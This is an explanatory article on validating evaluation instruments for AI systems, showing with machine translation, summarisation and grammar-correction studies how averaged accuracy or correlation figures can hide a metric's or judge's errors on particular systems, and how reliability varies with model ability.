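# How an overall accuracy figure can hide an evaluation tool's errors on the system being assessed

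## What it means to validate an evaluation instrument

An evaluation instrument is anything that turns an AI system's output into a score or a verdict. Developers use these instruments to compare versions of a model, and buyers use them to choose between products, because paying people to read every output is slow and expensive. Instruments make mistakes, so researchers check them against human judgment before relying on them. This check usually produces a single number, averaged over the outputs of many systems. But people who use the instrument tend to care about one system or the difference between two, and the average can hide the instrument's errors on those systems.

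Machine translation offers useful examples because researchers in the field have tested their evaluation instruments in public since 2008. Their oldest kind of instrument is the automatic metric. One such metric, chrF, measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a human-written reference translation. A language-model judge is a language model prompted to grade the output of other models, such as GPT-4.1 with instructions to score a translation's quality. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Tencent's IFMTBench has 7,344 items that test whether a translation respects constraints such as a glossary or a page layout, and part of its scoring rule is a language-model judge. Some instruments are classifiers, which give only a yes or a no. The Conference on Machine Translation, or WMT (2026), introduced a task of this kind, in which the instrument has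 to identify the translated segments that contain no errors.

### How a validation study works

Researchers use the term meta-evaluation for testing an evaluation instrument. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) describes meta-evaluation in translation as measuring agreement with human annotations "across a fixed pool of translation systems". The pool is often small. The WMT data from 2023 and 2024 covered in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) had 12 to 26 systems per language pair.

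*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes the full procedure as carried out in the 2025 round of WMT. The organisers first collected outputs, which were translations by about 20 systems for each of 16 language pairs, on source texts chosen to be hard. They then obtained reference labels, the human ratings treated as correct in the study. For 14 of the language pairs, annotators marked the errors in each translation and then scored it on a slider from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). For the other two, the marked errors determined the score, generally with one point off for a minor error and five for a major one. To save effort, the organisers showed annotators only the half of the source texts on which the systems' translations differed most.

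The third step was to run 48 instruments on the same translations. They included old metrics such as chrF, models trained on earlier human ratings, and twelve general-purpose language models given the same prompt. Finally, the organisers computed how well each instrument agreed with the annotators in each language and averaged the results, weighting the languages equally.

Reference labels are only the best available approximation of the truth. In *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), ten annotators scored the same 651 translations from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged 15.6 points. When an instrument's score differs from one annotator's, either score may be wrong.

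### The figures that summarise agreement

Researchers traditionally use correlation to summarize how well an instrument's scores agree with human scores. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, while Spearman's and Kendall's use only their order. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One* (2025) distinguishes two levels at which researchers compute correlation. At the segment level, each translation is a data point. At the system level, the researcher first averages the scores of each system's outputs, so a study of 20 systems has 20 data points however many sentences they translated.

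Pairwise accuracy is the fraction of all pairs of systems, or of translations of the same source, for which the instrument and the reference labels prefer the same one. It uses only the order of the scores, not their size. With 20 systems there are 190 pairs, so an instrument that orders 152 of them correctly has a pairwise accuracy of 0.8. Soft pairwise accuracy also takes confidence into account, so an instrument loses credit for a clear preference where the human ratings are nearly tied.

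The choice of level can change which instrument looks best. In WMT25, GPT-4.1 had the highest system-level figure of any instrument, 0.849, compared with 0.791 for YiSi-1, an older metric based on similarity of meaning. At the segment level, YiSi-1 led with 0.558, and GPT-4.1 had only 0.489. Lavie and colleagues also give the mean of the two levels, which is nearly the same for both instruments (0.669 for GPT-4.1 and 0.674 for YiSi-1). That mean hides the fact that GPT-4.1 is better at ranking systems and YiSi-1 is better at ranking single translations. An instrument can be better at one task than the other because its random errors on single outputs largely cancel in a system's average, while a steady preference for one system's style still affects that system's score.

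Verdicts of right or wrong need to be summarized by both sensitivity, the share of correct answers that the instrument accepts, and specificity, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Suppose a judge marks 100 answers, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. It accepts 76 of the correct answers and rejects 8 of the wrong ones, so 84% of its verdicts are right. Its sensitivity is 0.95, but its specificity is only 0.40 because it accepts 12 of the 20 wrong answers. In total it accepts 88 answers, which puts the system's accuracy at 88% when the true figure is 80%.

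F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Precision is the share of flagged cases that belong to the class the instrument is meant to detect, and recall is the share of that class that it flags. For the judge just described, F1 is 0.90 if the class of interest is correct answers and 0.50 if it is wrong ones. F1 also rises when the class is common, since an instrument that flags everything has perfect recall and a precision equal to that class's share of all cases. WMT25 demonstrates this. It measured how well each instrument could detect catastrophic translations, those that annotators had scored below 10, and included as a control an instrument that reads only the source sentence. The control's F1 was 76% on English to Egyptian Arabic, one point below Claude 4's, and 8% on English to Serbian.

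Once an evaluation instrument scores well in validation, people use it on systems outside the study. The Tencent team tested its judge, TransRubric, on the WMT data for 2026. It scored 0.832, the mean of a segment-level and a system-level figure, against 0.746 for chrF. The team then used TransRubric as the main measure of its own new translation models. The largest of these averaged 88.50 points, and Qwen3.8-Max, its nearest rival among comparable models, averaged 88.02. A second judge ranked the two in the same order. Still, a half-point bias in TransRubric towards one model's style would be enough to produce that gap, and the 0.832 figure cannot rule out such a bias because it is an average over all the systems in the WMT pool.

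Strictly speaking, the 0.832 belongs to a different instrument. The WMT test used Gemini 3.6 Flash as the underlying model, whereas DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5 scored the new models. The team also tested this second pair of judges on its 651 translations and found a pairwise accuracy of 59.9%. Human annotators averaged 54.7% against the same expert-revised ratings, so the judges compare well with people, but the result of any single comparison is still far from certain.

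### Global and local accuracy

*Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (Deviyani and Diaz, 2025) distinguishes an instrument's global accuracy from its local accuracy. Global accuracy is measured over everything in the validation study, while local accuracy is measured within one context. A context is any meaningful subset of the evaluation data, such as the outputs of one system, one subject domain, or translations of one level of quality. The paper's constructed example gives the share of pairs that each of three metrics orders correctly in each of three contexts.

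| Context | Metric A | Metric B | Metric C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Y | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Z | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| All three (global) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

By global accuracy, A and B are equally good and C looks useless, since it orders only half of the pairs correctly, as a coin toss would. But C is the best choice for someone who works only in context Z, where it orders nine pairs in ten correctly, compared with seven for B. A is worse than no instrument there because it orders seven pairs in ten wrongly, so a developer who trusted it would usually keep the worse of two versions. B is the sensible choice for someone who does not know which context will come up. These numbers are invented, but Deviyani and Diaz also found that accuracy varied between contexts when they measured real metrics.

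Global accuracy is an average of the local accuracies, weighted by each context's share of the cases, so accuracy in one context can be well below the global figure. If a context holds a share w of the cases and global accuracy is G, local accuracy there can be as low as (G − (1 − w)) / w, which is its value when the instrument is right about every case elsewhere. If that expression is negative, the minimum is zero. With three equal contexts and a global accuracy of 0.7, local accuracy in one of them can be as low as 0.1.

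The minimum accuracy that an overall figure guarantees falls quickly for smaller subsets of comparisons, and the comparisons involving a single system are a small subset. Among 20 systems, any one of them appears in 19 of the 190 pairs, or 10%. An instrument with a pairwise accuracy of 0.90 could therefore be wrong in every comparison that involves that system. The best instruments in WMT25 reached about 0.85. Errors are unlikely to be so concentrated on one system, but the overall figure alone cannot rule it out. Assurance about that system has to come from labels on its own outputs or from a reason to think that the instrument treats all systems alike.

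Milder versions of this problem do occur. GEMBA-v2, a language-model judge built on GPT-4.1 mini, was among the better instruments in WMT25 overall, at 0.672. Some translation systems in that study wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet although the task called for Cyrillic. Such failures were a large part of what the test for catastrophic translations had to catch. On English to Serbian, GEMBA-v2 had an F1 of 29%, compared with 86% for a second human annotator. The 29% is a generous figure because Lavie and colleagues chose the cut-off score that gave each instrument its best F1.

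### The yardstick requirement

The idea that an instrument should work the same way on everything it measures is much older than language models. In *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone set out what would make a numerical scale of people's opinions valid, for example one running from pacifism to militarism. He wrote that a yardstick would be less trustworthy to the extent that its measurements depended on whether the object was a rug, a picture or a piece of paper. Within the range of objects an instrument is meant for, "its function must be independent of the object of measurement". Later writers turned this requirement into several formal conditions, which are not equivalent.

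Thurstone built his scales by having two or three hundred judges sort statements of opinion into eleven piles, from one extreme to the other. A statement's value was the median of its placements. He recognized that the judges' own opinions might distort these values, so he proposed having militarists and pacifists build separate scales from the same statements to see whether the scales matched.

In *The Influence of Individual Opinion on Construction of An Attitude Scale* (1932), E. D. Hinckley tested whether judges' own opinions affect the scale built from their judgments. He compared a scale to an inch, which must be the same length on a desk and on a rug. He had students sort 114 statements about the social position of Black Americans. The scale values from white students hostile to Black people correlated at 0.980 with those from sympathetic white students and at 0.935 with those from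 Black students. Hinckley concluded that the judges' opinions did not affect the scale.

Hinckley's conclusion did not hold up well. *Reference scale and placement of items with the own categories procedure* (LaFave and Sherif, 1968) reports earlier work by Hovland and Sherif in which judges with widely different views on the same issue placed some statements differently, especially the supposedly neutral ones. Hinckley may have missed this partly because of how he cleaned his data. He discarded every judge who had put 30 or more statements in one pile, assuming they had been careless, and he noted that this bunching was most common among the Black students. When LaFave and Sherif let people choose their own number of piles, those with the strongest stake in the issue used the fewest: 7% of the Black students used five or more, against 36% of white students from ordinary classes. Hinckley's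 rule may well have removed the judges whose views affected their sorting most. A correlation over all 114 statements was also a weak test for a shift in the middle of the scale, because almost everyone agrees on the statements at the two extremes, and that agreement is enough to keep the correlation high.

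## How an overall figure depends on which systems are included

The weights that turn local accuracies into global accuracy come from the make-up of the validation study. Suppose a study covers K contexts. If the instrument has accuracy a₁ in the first context, which holds a share w₁ of the cases, and so on up to the last, then global accuracy is

G = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

The accuracies depend on the instrument and on the outputs it scores. The shares depend only on which cases the researchers collected.

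A language-model judge might give the right verdict on 95% of the answers from each of nine older systems and on 55% of the answers from a new one. With equal numbers of answers from each system, its overall accuracy would be 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.91. Developers of the new system who read that figure would expect nine wrong verdicts per hundred answers but would get 45. With the same judge, researchers would report 95% if they left the new system out and 75% if half of the answers came from it.

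The weights in an overall average are partly a matter of convention. In the 2025 round of WMT, Lavie and colleagues reported the 14 language pairs that had reference translations separately from the two that did not. At the system level, GPT-4.1 led GEMBA-v2 by 0.849 to 0.811 in the larger group and trailed it by 0.725 to 0.764 in the smaller one. If all 16 language pairs count equally, GPT-4.1 leads by 0.83 to 0.81. If the two groups count equally, the two tie at 0.79. Neither average is a suitable guide for someone who mostly scores translations without a reference.

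The mix of systems also changes over time. BLEU, the best-known translation metric, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference and penalises short output. It has hardly changed since 2002, but its correlation with human ratings on English–German and German–English changed every year from 2006 to 2016, according to *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020). The paper suggests that the correlations before 2013 may have been low because the evaluations included strong rule-based systems, which tended to get low BLEU scores. Few such systems were left by 2016, and most metrics correlate well with human ratings on the neural systems that followed.

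### Differences between systems and within them

Correlation does not average in the same way as accuracy. When a researcher pools the outputs of several systems, the pooled correlation can be higher than the correlation within any of them. To see why, write each output's score as its system's mean plus a deviation from that mean. The covariance of the human scores H and the metric scores M then splits into two parts:

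Cov(H, M) = covariance of the system means + average covariance within systems

The variances of H and M split in the same way, and Pearson's correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations.

Suppose two systems have the same number of outputs. The mean human score and the mean metric score are both −2 for one system and both +2 for the other. Within each system, the two scores each have variance 1 and are unrelated. When the outputs are pooled, the covariance is 4, which comes entirely from the difference between the systems' means, and each score has variance 4 + 1 = 5. The pooled correlation is therefore 4/5 = 0.8, even though the metric does not separate good outputs from bad ones within either system. If the means were −0.5 and +0.5 instead, the correlation would be 0.25/1.25 = 0.2.

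Pooling can also make a useful metric look bad. If the correlation within each system is 0.5 but the metric puts the two systems in the wrong order, with means of (−2, +2) and (+2, −2), the total covariance is −4 + 0.5 = −3.5 and the pooled correlation is −0.7. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. The metric would still help a developer choose among one system's outputs, but it would mislead a buyer choosing between the systems.

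A system-level correlation depends heavily on how much the systems differ in quality. For example, a tool's system scores might differ from true quality by random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the systems' true quality has a standard deviation of 12 points, the scores correlate with it at 12/√(12² + 5²) = 0.92. If true quality has a standard deviation of only 3 points, the correlation is 3/√(3² + 5²) = 0.51. The errors are the same size in both cases, but they disrupt the ranking more when the systems are close together. This effect is called restriction of range, and it also applies to reliability coefficients.

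A low correlation among similar systems therefore has two possible explanations. The evaluation tool may make larger errors on those systems, or its usual errors may be too large for it to detect the small differences in quality between them. The right fix depends on the cause, because adding test sentences reduces only random errors.

### Outlier systems in machine translation

In its early years, WMT ranked metrics by Spearman's coefficient, which harshly penalised them for swapping two systems with nearly equal scores. It switched to Pearson's correlation in 2014, but the 2019 round raised doubts about that too. Over all the systems in a language pair, the leading metrics typically correlated with human ratings at around 0.9. But in seven of the 18 language pairs, the correlation fell as the organisers narrowed the pool to the best systems, and it was near zero or negative when only four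 were left. Metrics seemed to fail on strong systems, which are the ones researchers most want to compare.

Mathur and colleagues tested this explanation on the same data. If metrics failed on strong systems, the correlation should have fallen most in the four language pairs where the best systems came close to human quality. It did fall for German–English and English–German, but it held steady for English–Russian and rose for English–Chinese. It also fell for English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human quality.

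They then kept the number of systems constant by sorting the systems by human rating and computing the correlation over a moving window, from the worst four systems to the best four. On German–English, both BLEU and chrF correlated perfectly with the human ratings for the systems ranked second to fifth, but for the top four the correlation was −1. Windows of eight gave steadier values, and the correlation showed no consistent trend with system quality in any language pair.

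Chance alone would produce such swings. If a metric is unrelated to quality and both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the correlation over four systems is equally likely to be any value from −1 to 1, so one result in five will lie beyond ±0.8. With eight systems, fewer than one in fifty will. The 2019 data therefore do not show that metrics are worse on strong systems, and with 10 to 15 systems in a typical language pair, they could not have ruled it out either.

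Mathur and colleagues considered outliers a more serious problem. A system that is far worse than the rest is easy to recognise, and a metric that gives it a low score gets a high Pearson correlation even if it orders the other systems badly. English–German had 22 systems, including two outliers. In random samples of ten systems, every metric's correlation with human ratings was above 0.97 whenever the sample included the more extreme outlier.

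They identified outliers using only the human ratings. For each system, they divided the distance between its rating and the median rating by 1.483 times the median of all such distances, and they removed the system if the result was above 2.5. The more familiar method, which counts standard deviations from the mean, works less well because an outlier shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation. The table shows Pearson's correlation for three metrics before and after removal. YiSi-2 is a version of YiSi-1 that compares the translation with the source sentence instead of a reference translation.

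| Language pair | Systems | BLEU | YiSi-1 | YiSi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Kazakh | 11 → 9 | 0.85 → 0.58 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.34 → 0.69 |
| English–German | 22 → 20 | 0.97 → 0.81 | 0.99 → 0.92 | 0.92 → −0.01 |
| English–Russian | 12 → 11 | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.99 → 0.98 | −0.77 → 0.13 |
| Gujarati–English | 11 → 10 | 0.83 → 0.97 | 0.92 → 1.00 | −0.57 → 0.82 |

YiSi-2's results on English–German are a real instance of the two-system example above. Its correlation of 0.92 with human ratings came entirely from two bad systems, and its scores for the other 20 were unrelated to those ratings. The outliers also hid differences between metrics. BLEU's correlation was only 0.02 lower than YiSi-1's with the outliers included, but 0.11 lower without them.

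BLEU's fall from 0.85 to 0.58 on English–Kazakh is imprecise because, with nine systems, a conventional 95% interval around 0.58 runs from about −0.1 to 0.9. Removing outliers also narrows the range of scores, so we should expect any imperfect metric's correlation to fall somewhat. The results across language pairs are better evidence, since removing outliers lowered BLEU's correlation in ten of the twelve pairs in the study that contained them.

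Researchers should not always discard outliers, because doing so can hide a metric's errors. On Gujarati–English, most metrics scored a bad system too high, and removing that system made the metrics look better than they were. On English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave one poor system a very high score, which produced the correlation of −0.77. These errors are serious because a metric that cannot recognise the worst system in the pool is unsafe for anyone who might be testing a bad one. Mathur and colleagues therefore chose a removal rule that does not consider human and metric scores together. A rule that did would remove systems on which the two disagree, and with them the evidence of the metric's mistakes. Even with their own rule, they advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers. That correlation shows whether a metric can order systems of ordinary quality, but the full pool is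 needed to show whether it can catch a very bad one.

Neither correlation shows how far a researcher can trust a particular lead. Mathur and colleagues compared human judgments with metric scores on 1,362 pairs of systems. When BLEU showed no statistically significant difference, people still judged one system to be better in half of the pairs. When BLEU showed a significant difference of up to 3 points, people saw no significant difference in more than half. Even at 3 to 5 points, about a quarter of the pairs were of similar quality. Most papers at the time reported gains of 1 to 2 BLEU points, which matched a real improvement only about half the time. Consulting a second metric didn't help much, because more than half of the wrong decisions by any one of the five metrics were also made by the other four.

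### Easy pairs in summarisation

Rank-based measures limit the influence of an extreme score, but they still depend on how many easy comparisons the pool contains. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) measured this effect for systems that summarise news articles. It used two datasets, SummEval with 16 systems and REALSumm with 25, in which people had rated 100 summaries from each system.

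They used Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, pairwise accuracy equals (1 + τ)/2. They recomputed τ on only those pairs of systems whose metric scores were close together. They chose pairs by the gap in metric scores because a researcher sees that gap when deciding whether a new system is an improvement.

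BERTScore, which compares a summary with a reference using a language model's representations of the words, had a τ of 0.77 over all pairs in SummEval but only 0.42 on the closest fifth. These values correspond to accuracies of about 88% and 71%. The weighted-average formula implies that BERTScore was right about 93% of the time on the other four-fifths. A study with a larger share of close pairs would have reported a lower overall figure for the same metric.

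ROUGE, the most widely used summarisation metric, counts word sequences shared with a reference summary. Deutsch and colleagues surveyed recent papers and found an average reported improvement of 0.5 ROUGE points. On pairs of systems no more than 0.5 points apart, ROUGE had a τ of 0.08 in SummEval and 0.0 in REALSumm, compared with 0.45 and 0.73 over all pairs. Its respectable overall figures came mostly from pairs with gaps of 5 or 10 points, where few researchers need a metric to tell which system is better.

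Deutsch and colleagues are cautious about these numbers. Sixteen systems make 120 pairs, so the closest fifth is 24 pairs, and BERTScore's 71% is about 17 of them. The human ratings are also noisy. When they drew two random sets of 100 documents and ranked the systems by human rating on each, the two rankings agreed with a τ of at most about 0.85. Close pairs probably account for much of the disagreement.

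Noise in the reference labels lowers measured accuracy even if the metric is perfect. Suppose the human ratings put a close pair in the right order 70% of the time. A perfect metric would then agree with the ratings on 70% of close pairs, which is about BERTScore's result. If the metric's errors are also independent of the raters', ROUGE's 54% agreement in SummEval would mean that it ordered 60% of close pairs correctly. Better labels might therefore be more likely to show that BERTScore is accurate on close pairs than that ROUGE is, but the 70% is only an illustration. Deutsch and colleagues recommend collecting direct human comparisons between similar systems, where extra labels would be most informative, and reporting a metric's correlation at several sizes of gap between systems.

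They also point out that a metric can be useful to a field even if it is unreliable on single comparisons. Because τ over all pairs is positive, a long series of improvements in ROUGE probably leads to better summaries, even though many of the individual improvements do not. But a positive overall τ is little help to someone choosing between two systems.

### Changing the systems in grammar correction

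Research on grammatical error correction offers a more direct test, because the texts can stay the same while the systems change. For *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024) had three native speakers of English rank corrections of student essays. An earlier dataset had human rankings for the same essays, but the corrections came from non-neural systems from 2014. The new dataset includes the output of 11 neural systems and GPT-3.5, two sets of human corrections, and the uncorrected text.

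The metrics ranked differently on the new systems. GoToScorer, which gives more credit for corrections that few systems got right, ranked tenth of eleven metrics on the old systems, with a correlation of 0.691, and first on the new ones, with 0.929. GLEU, a variant of BLEU, rose from last place to fourth. The Scribendi Score, which depends partly on the probability a language model assigns to the corrected sentence, fell from fifth (0.890) to tenth (0.631). The annotators also changed, so the change of systems may not account for all of these differences. Still, a metric chosen for its rank on the old systems could be a poor choice for the new ones.

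Kobayashi and colleagues also varied the pool of systems within their own dataset. They started with 12 sets of corrections, made up of the output of the neural systems other than GPT-3.5 and one set in which experts had made only minimal changes. They then added either the uncorrected text or two sets of sentences rewritten freely for fluency, one by human experts and one by GPT-3.5. The annotators had ranked the fluent rewrites first and second and the uncorrected text last. The table gives Pearson's correlation at the system level. M² and ERRANT compare a system's edits with those in a reference correction. SOME uses a language model trained on human ratings and needs no reference.

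| Metric | 12 sets | With uncorrected text | With fluent rewrites | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M² | 0.791 | 0.928 | −0.239 | 0.566 |
| ERRANT | 0.697 | 0.925 | −0.502 | 0.404 |
| GLEU | 0.847 | 0.957 | −0.039 | 0.453 |
| SOME | 0.892 | 0.965 | 0.931 | 0.947 |

The choice of which systems to include can support almost any verdict on M². Including the uncorrected text raises M²'s agreement with human rankings, but this agreement is trivial, because an edit-based metric gives unedited text the lowest possible score and people also rank it last. Including the fluent rewrites exposes a real fault, since M² gives low scores to the corrections that people like best. Adding 14 more reference corrections hardly helped, raising M²'s figure only from −0.239 to −0.149.

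The case for keeping some outliers in the pool is strong here. The fluent rewrites were unusual in 2024, and a researcher following a purely statistical rule might have removed them. But they were also the best corrections in the study, and one set came from the kind of general-purpose language model that many people now use to correct their writing. A figure computed without them would have reflected the metric's accuracy on earlier systems better than its accuracy on the systems it would later be used to assess. SOME is the safer choice because its correlation stays near 0.9 or above in every column.

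Kobayashi and colleagues repeated the moving-window analysis on the 12 sets. With windows of four, the correlations of most metrics swung between positive and negative, and with windows of eight they were fairly stable. M², ERRANT and GLEU often had no correlation or a negative correlation with the human ranking. They conclude that most metrics are not precise enough to separate strong systems. Correlations over four data points are weak support for that conclusion. The comparison between metrics is more persuasive, because the correlations for SOME and IMPARA, another trained metric, stayed relatively high in the same windows where the other metrics did poorly.

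### How WMT validates instruments now

In 2021, WMT adopted pairwise accuracy as its system-level measure, which greatly reduces the effect of an outlier but doesn't remove it. Suppose a metric correctly orders 30 of the 45 pairs among ten systems, an accuracy of 0.67. Adding one system far worse than the rest creates ten more pairs. If the metric orders them all correctly, its accuracy rises to 40/55, or 0.73. An outlier can change Pearson's correlation much more, as it did for YiSi-2 on English–German.

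Since 2024 the system-level measure has been soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, the researcher computes two p-values by resampling the test segments. One measures how strongly the human ratings support ranking system A above system B, and the other does the same for the instrument's scores. The credit for the pair is one minus the absolute difference between the p-values. If the human ratings are tied (p = 0.5) and the instrument's scores clearly favor one system (p = 0.02), the credit is 0.52. If the instrument's scores favor it only weakly (p = 0.4), the credit is 0.9. Plain pairwise accuracy would give 1 or 0 in both cases, depending on which system was slightly ahead.

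Soft pairwise accuracy gave scores similar to the plain version's in WMT25. When Lavie and colleagues computed both, GPT-4.1's score was the same on each and YiSi-1's differed by only 0.004. The main benefit of the soft version was that it separated the evaluation tools into 20 statistically distinct groups, compared with 10 for the plain version. The soft version is still an average over pairs of systems, so including many easy pairs will raise it.

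At the segment level, WMT25 compared only translations of the same source text. Hard texts get low scores from both people and metrics, so a metric can get a good pooled correlation just by scoring difficult texts lower. Differences between systems can inflate a pooled correlation in the same way. The control that reads only the source text is a useful check because it gives every translation of a text the same score. Its segment-level figure under WMT25's measure was 0.193, compared with 0.558 for YiSi-1, and all of it came from translations that the annotators had scored as equal.

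According to *Hy-MT3*, the 2026 round kept soft pairwise accuracy for systems but replaced the segment-level measure with Pairwise Difference Pearson, which comes from *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*. For two translations of the same source, the researcher subtracts one human score from the other, does the same with the metric scores, and correlates the two sets of differences across the whole test set. Unlike a count of correctly ordered pairs, this correlation also reflects how well the metric captures the size of the differences. Subtraction removes the effect of a hard source text but not that of a bad system, whose translations differ from the others by a large margin on many texts. The old sensitivity to outlier systems may therefore have returned at the segment level.

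Whatever measure they use, evaluators must still choose which systems to include. The WMT25 organisers sought a wide range of translation quality, which helps to reveal gross failures but also adds pairs that are easy to rank. Some of the translation systems had also been tuned to score well on automatic metrics. Lavie and colleagues recomputed the results on systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. COMET-22, a metric trained on human ratings and a common target for tuning, rose from 0.709 to 0.770. BLEU stayed at about 0.77, so its clear lead over COMET-22 became a tie. The higher COMET-22 figure is the relevant one for a developer who has never trained a system against that metric. For a developer who has, even the lower figure is probably too high, because it averages over many systems that were not trained this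 way.

For the same reason, figures from different years are not comparable. The best system-level result was 0.849 in WMT25 and 0.924 in WMT26. The evaluation tools may well have improved, but the WMT26 figure covers different translation systems and eight language pairs instead of 14, and the annotators that year saw three translations side by side.

For comparing two particular systems, another analysis in WMT25 is more useful than the headline figures. Lavie and colleagues estimated how large a lead must be for an 80% chance that human ratings would also show a significant difference. The required lead was 3.0 points for BLEU and 6.1 points for GPT-4.1, which scores on a 100-point scale. Leads of only 0.87 and 1.5 points, respectively, gave an 80% chance of passing a significance test on the instrument's own scores. A 3-point lead from GPT-4.1 would thus usually be statistically significant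 but fall well short of the 6.1-point threshold for agreement with human ratings. These thresholds pool 14 language pairs with about 20 systems in each, so they are also averages, and a system that the judge scores unusually generously would need a larger lead.

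## Why a test can be precise for some models and not for others

A benchmark can be precise for one model and imprecise for another even if it scores every answer correctly. It has a limited number of questions, and another set of equally suitable questions would give each model a slightly different score. How much this chance variation matters depends on how hard the questions are for the model. Educational testers have a well-developed theory of this problem, which also applies to AI benchmarks.

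### Reliability belongs to a set of scores

Classical test theory treats each observed score as the sum of a true score and a random error. The true score, as Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, explain, is the average score that a test taker would get over many repetitions of the testing procedure. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variance of the observed scores is the sum of the true variance and the error variance. Reliability is the true scores' share of that total:

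reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

It also equals the correlation we would expect between scores on two equivalent versions of the test.

Suppose a benchmark's errors have a variance of 4. One researcher tests a varied group of models, whose true scores have a variance of 16, and finds a reliability of 16/(16 + 4) = 0.80. Another tests only the leading models, whose true scores have a variance of 4, and finds a reliability of 4/(4 + 4) = 0.50. The questions, the scoring rule and the size of the errors are the same in both studies. Reliability is therefore a property of scores in a particular population of models, not of the benchmark itself. Testing a narrower range of models lowers a metric's correlation with human ratings for the same reason.

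The standard error of measurement is the standard deviation of the errors, which is 2 points in both groups. Lee and Harris note that it depends relatively little on the group tested, so it is often more useful for assessing a single model. A model that scores 70 on this benchmark probably has a true score between 66 and 74. For the difference between two models, the standard error is 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points, so a lead has to be about 5.5 points to be statistically significant. Because the standard error is in the units of the test, we cannot use it to compare benchmarks with different scales.

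Both figures depend on what counts as a repetition. A developer could repeat a benchmark with new questions, a reworded prompt, a new random seed or a second run of the judge, and each adds its own variation. Lee and Harris give the example of an investigator who wants to know whether applicants to a degree programme would keep their rank order with different questions on a different day. If the investigator measures only how well the parts of a single sitting agree, the result leaves out day-to-day variation and probably overstates reliability. A developer who runs a benchmark once, with one prompt, and estimates the error by resampling the questions has the same problem.

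High reliability doesn't rule out bias either. A language-model judge that favours one model's style will favour it in every repetition, so the bias becomes part of that model's true score. Suppose such biases are unrelated to quality and add 4 to the true-score variance across the varied group of models above. Reliability then rises from 16/20 = 0.80 to 20/24 = 0.83, even though the scores now measure quality less well.

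### The error at each level of ability

The standard error of measurement is an average over test takers. If half of the models on a leaderboard have a typical error of 1 point and the other half have one of 3 points, the overall figure is √((1² + 3²)/2) = 2.2 points, which is too high for the first half and too low for the second. The conditional standard error of measurement is the standard deviation of the scores that a test taker with a given true score would get over repeated testing.

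Item response theory offers a way to calculate it. This theory models the chance that a given test taker answers a given question correctly. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance depends only on the gap between the test taker's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits. When they are equal, a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7.

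A question tells us most about ability when we can't predict the answer. If a model is almost certain to get a question right, seeing it do so adds little to what we knew. The information function expresses this as a sum over all the questions in the test:

I(θ) = sum of P(1 − P)

The standard error of the ability estimate is approximately 1/√I(θ). Each question contributes at most 0.25, which it does when P is 50%.

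A benchmark of 100 equally difficult questions provides 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 units of information about a model with a 50% chance of answering each correctly, so the standard error of the model's estimated ability is 1/√25 = 0.20 logits. For a model with a 98% chance, the benchmark provides only 100 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 1.96 units, and the standard error is 0.71 logits. The table adds intermediate cases and gives the standard error of the raw percentage score, √(P(1 − P)/100), where P is the chance of a correct answer.

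| Chance on each question | Information | Error in ability (logits) | Error in percentage score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 16 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 4.75 | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| 98% | 1.96 | 0.71 | 1.4 |

As a model's score rises from 50% toward 100%, the error in its percentage score shrinks, but the error in its estimated ability grows. A strong model's percentage varies little because the model rarely misses a question. But differences in ability also have very little effect on the percentage near the top. At 50%, one logit of ability is worth about 25 points, so an error of 5 points corresponds to 5/25 = 0.20 logits. At 98%, one logit is worth only about 2 points, so an error of 1.4 points corresponds to 0.71 logits.

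A benchmark becomes less precise for comparing models as their scores approach 100%, though a developer who sees only the percentages could easily conclude the opposite. Suppose one model is half a logit better than another. If the weaker model scores 50%, the expected gap is 12 points, about 1.8 times its standard error. If the weaker model scores 98%, the expected gap is 0.8 points, less than half its standard error. The benchmark would need about 16 times as many questions to detect the second gap as clearly as the first.

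The percentage is the right scale for estimating how often a model will fail on questions like these, but a small error in percentage points can still mislead. A model that misses 2 questions in 100 has an estimated failure rate of 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 7%. A company that has to pay for each failure would pay far more at the upper end of that range than at the lower end.

Adding more questions of the same kind is an inefficient way to restore precision. Measuring the 98% model's ability to within 0.20 logits would take about 1,280 of them. Harder questions work much better. If the developer replaced half of the original 100 questions with ones that the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, the error would fall from 0.71 to 0.27 logits.

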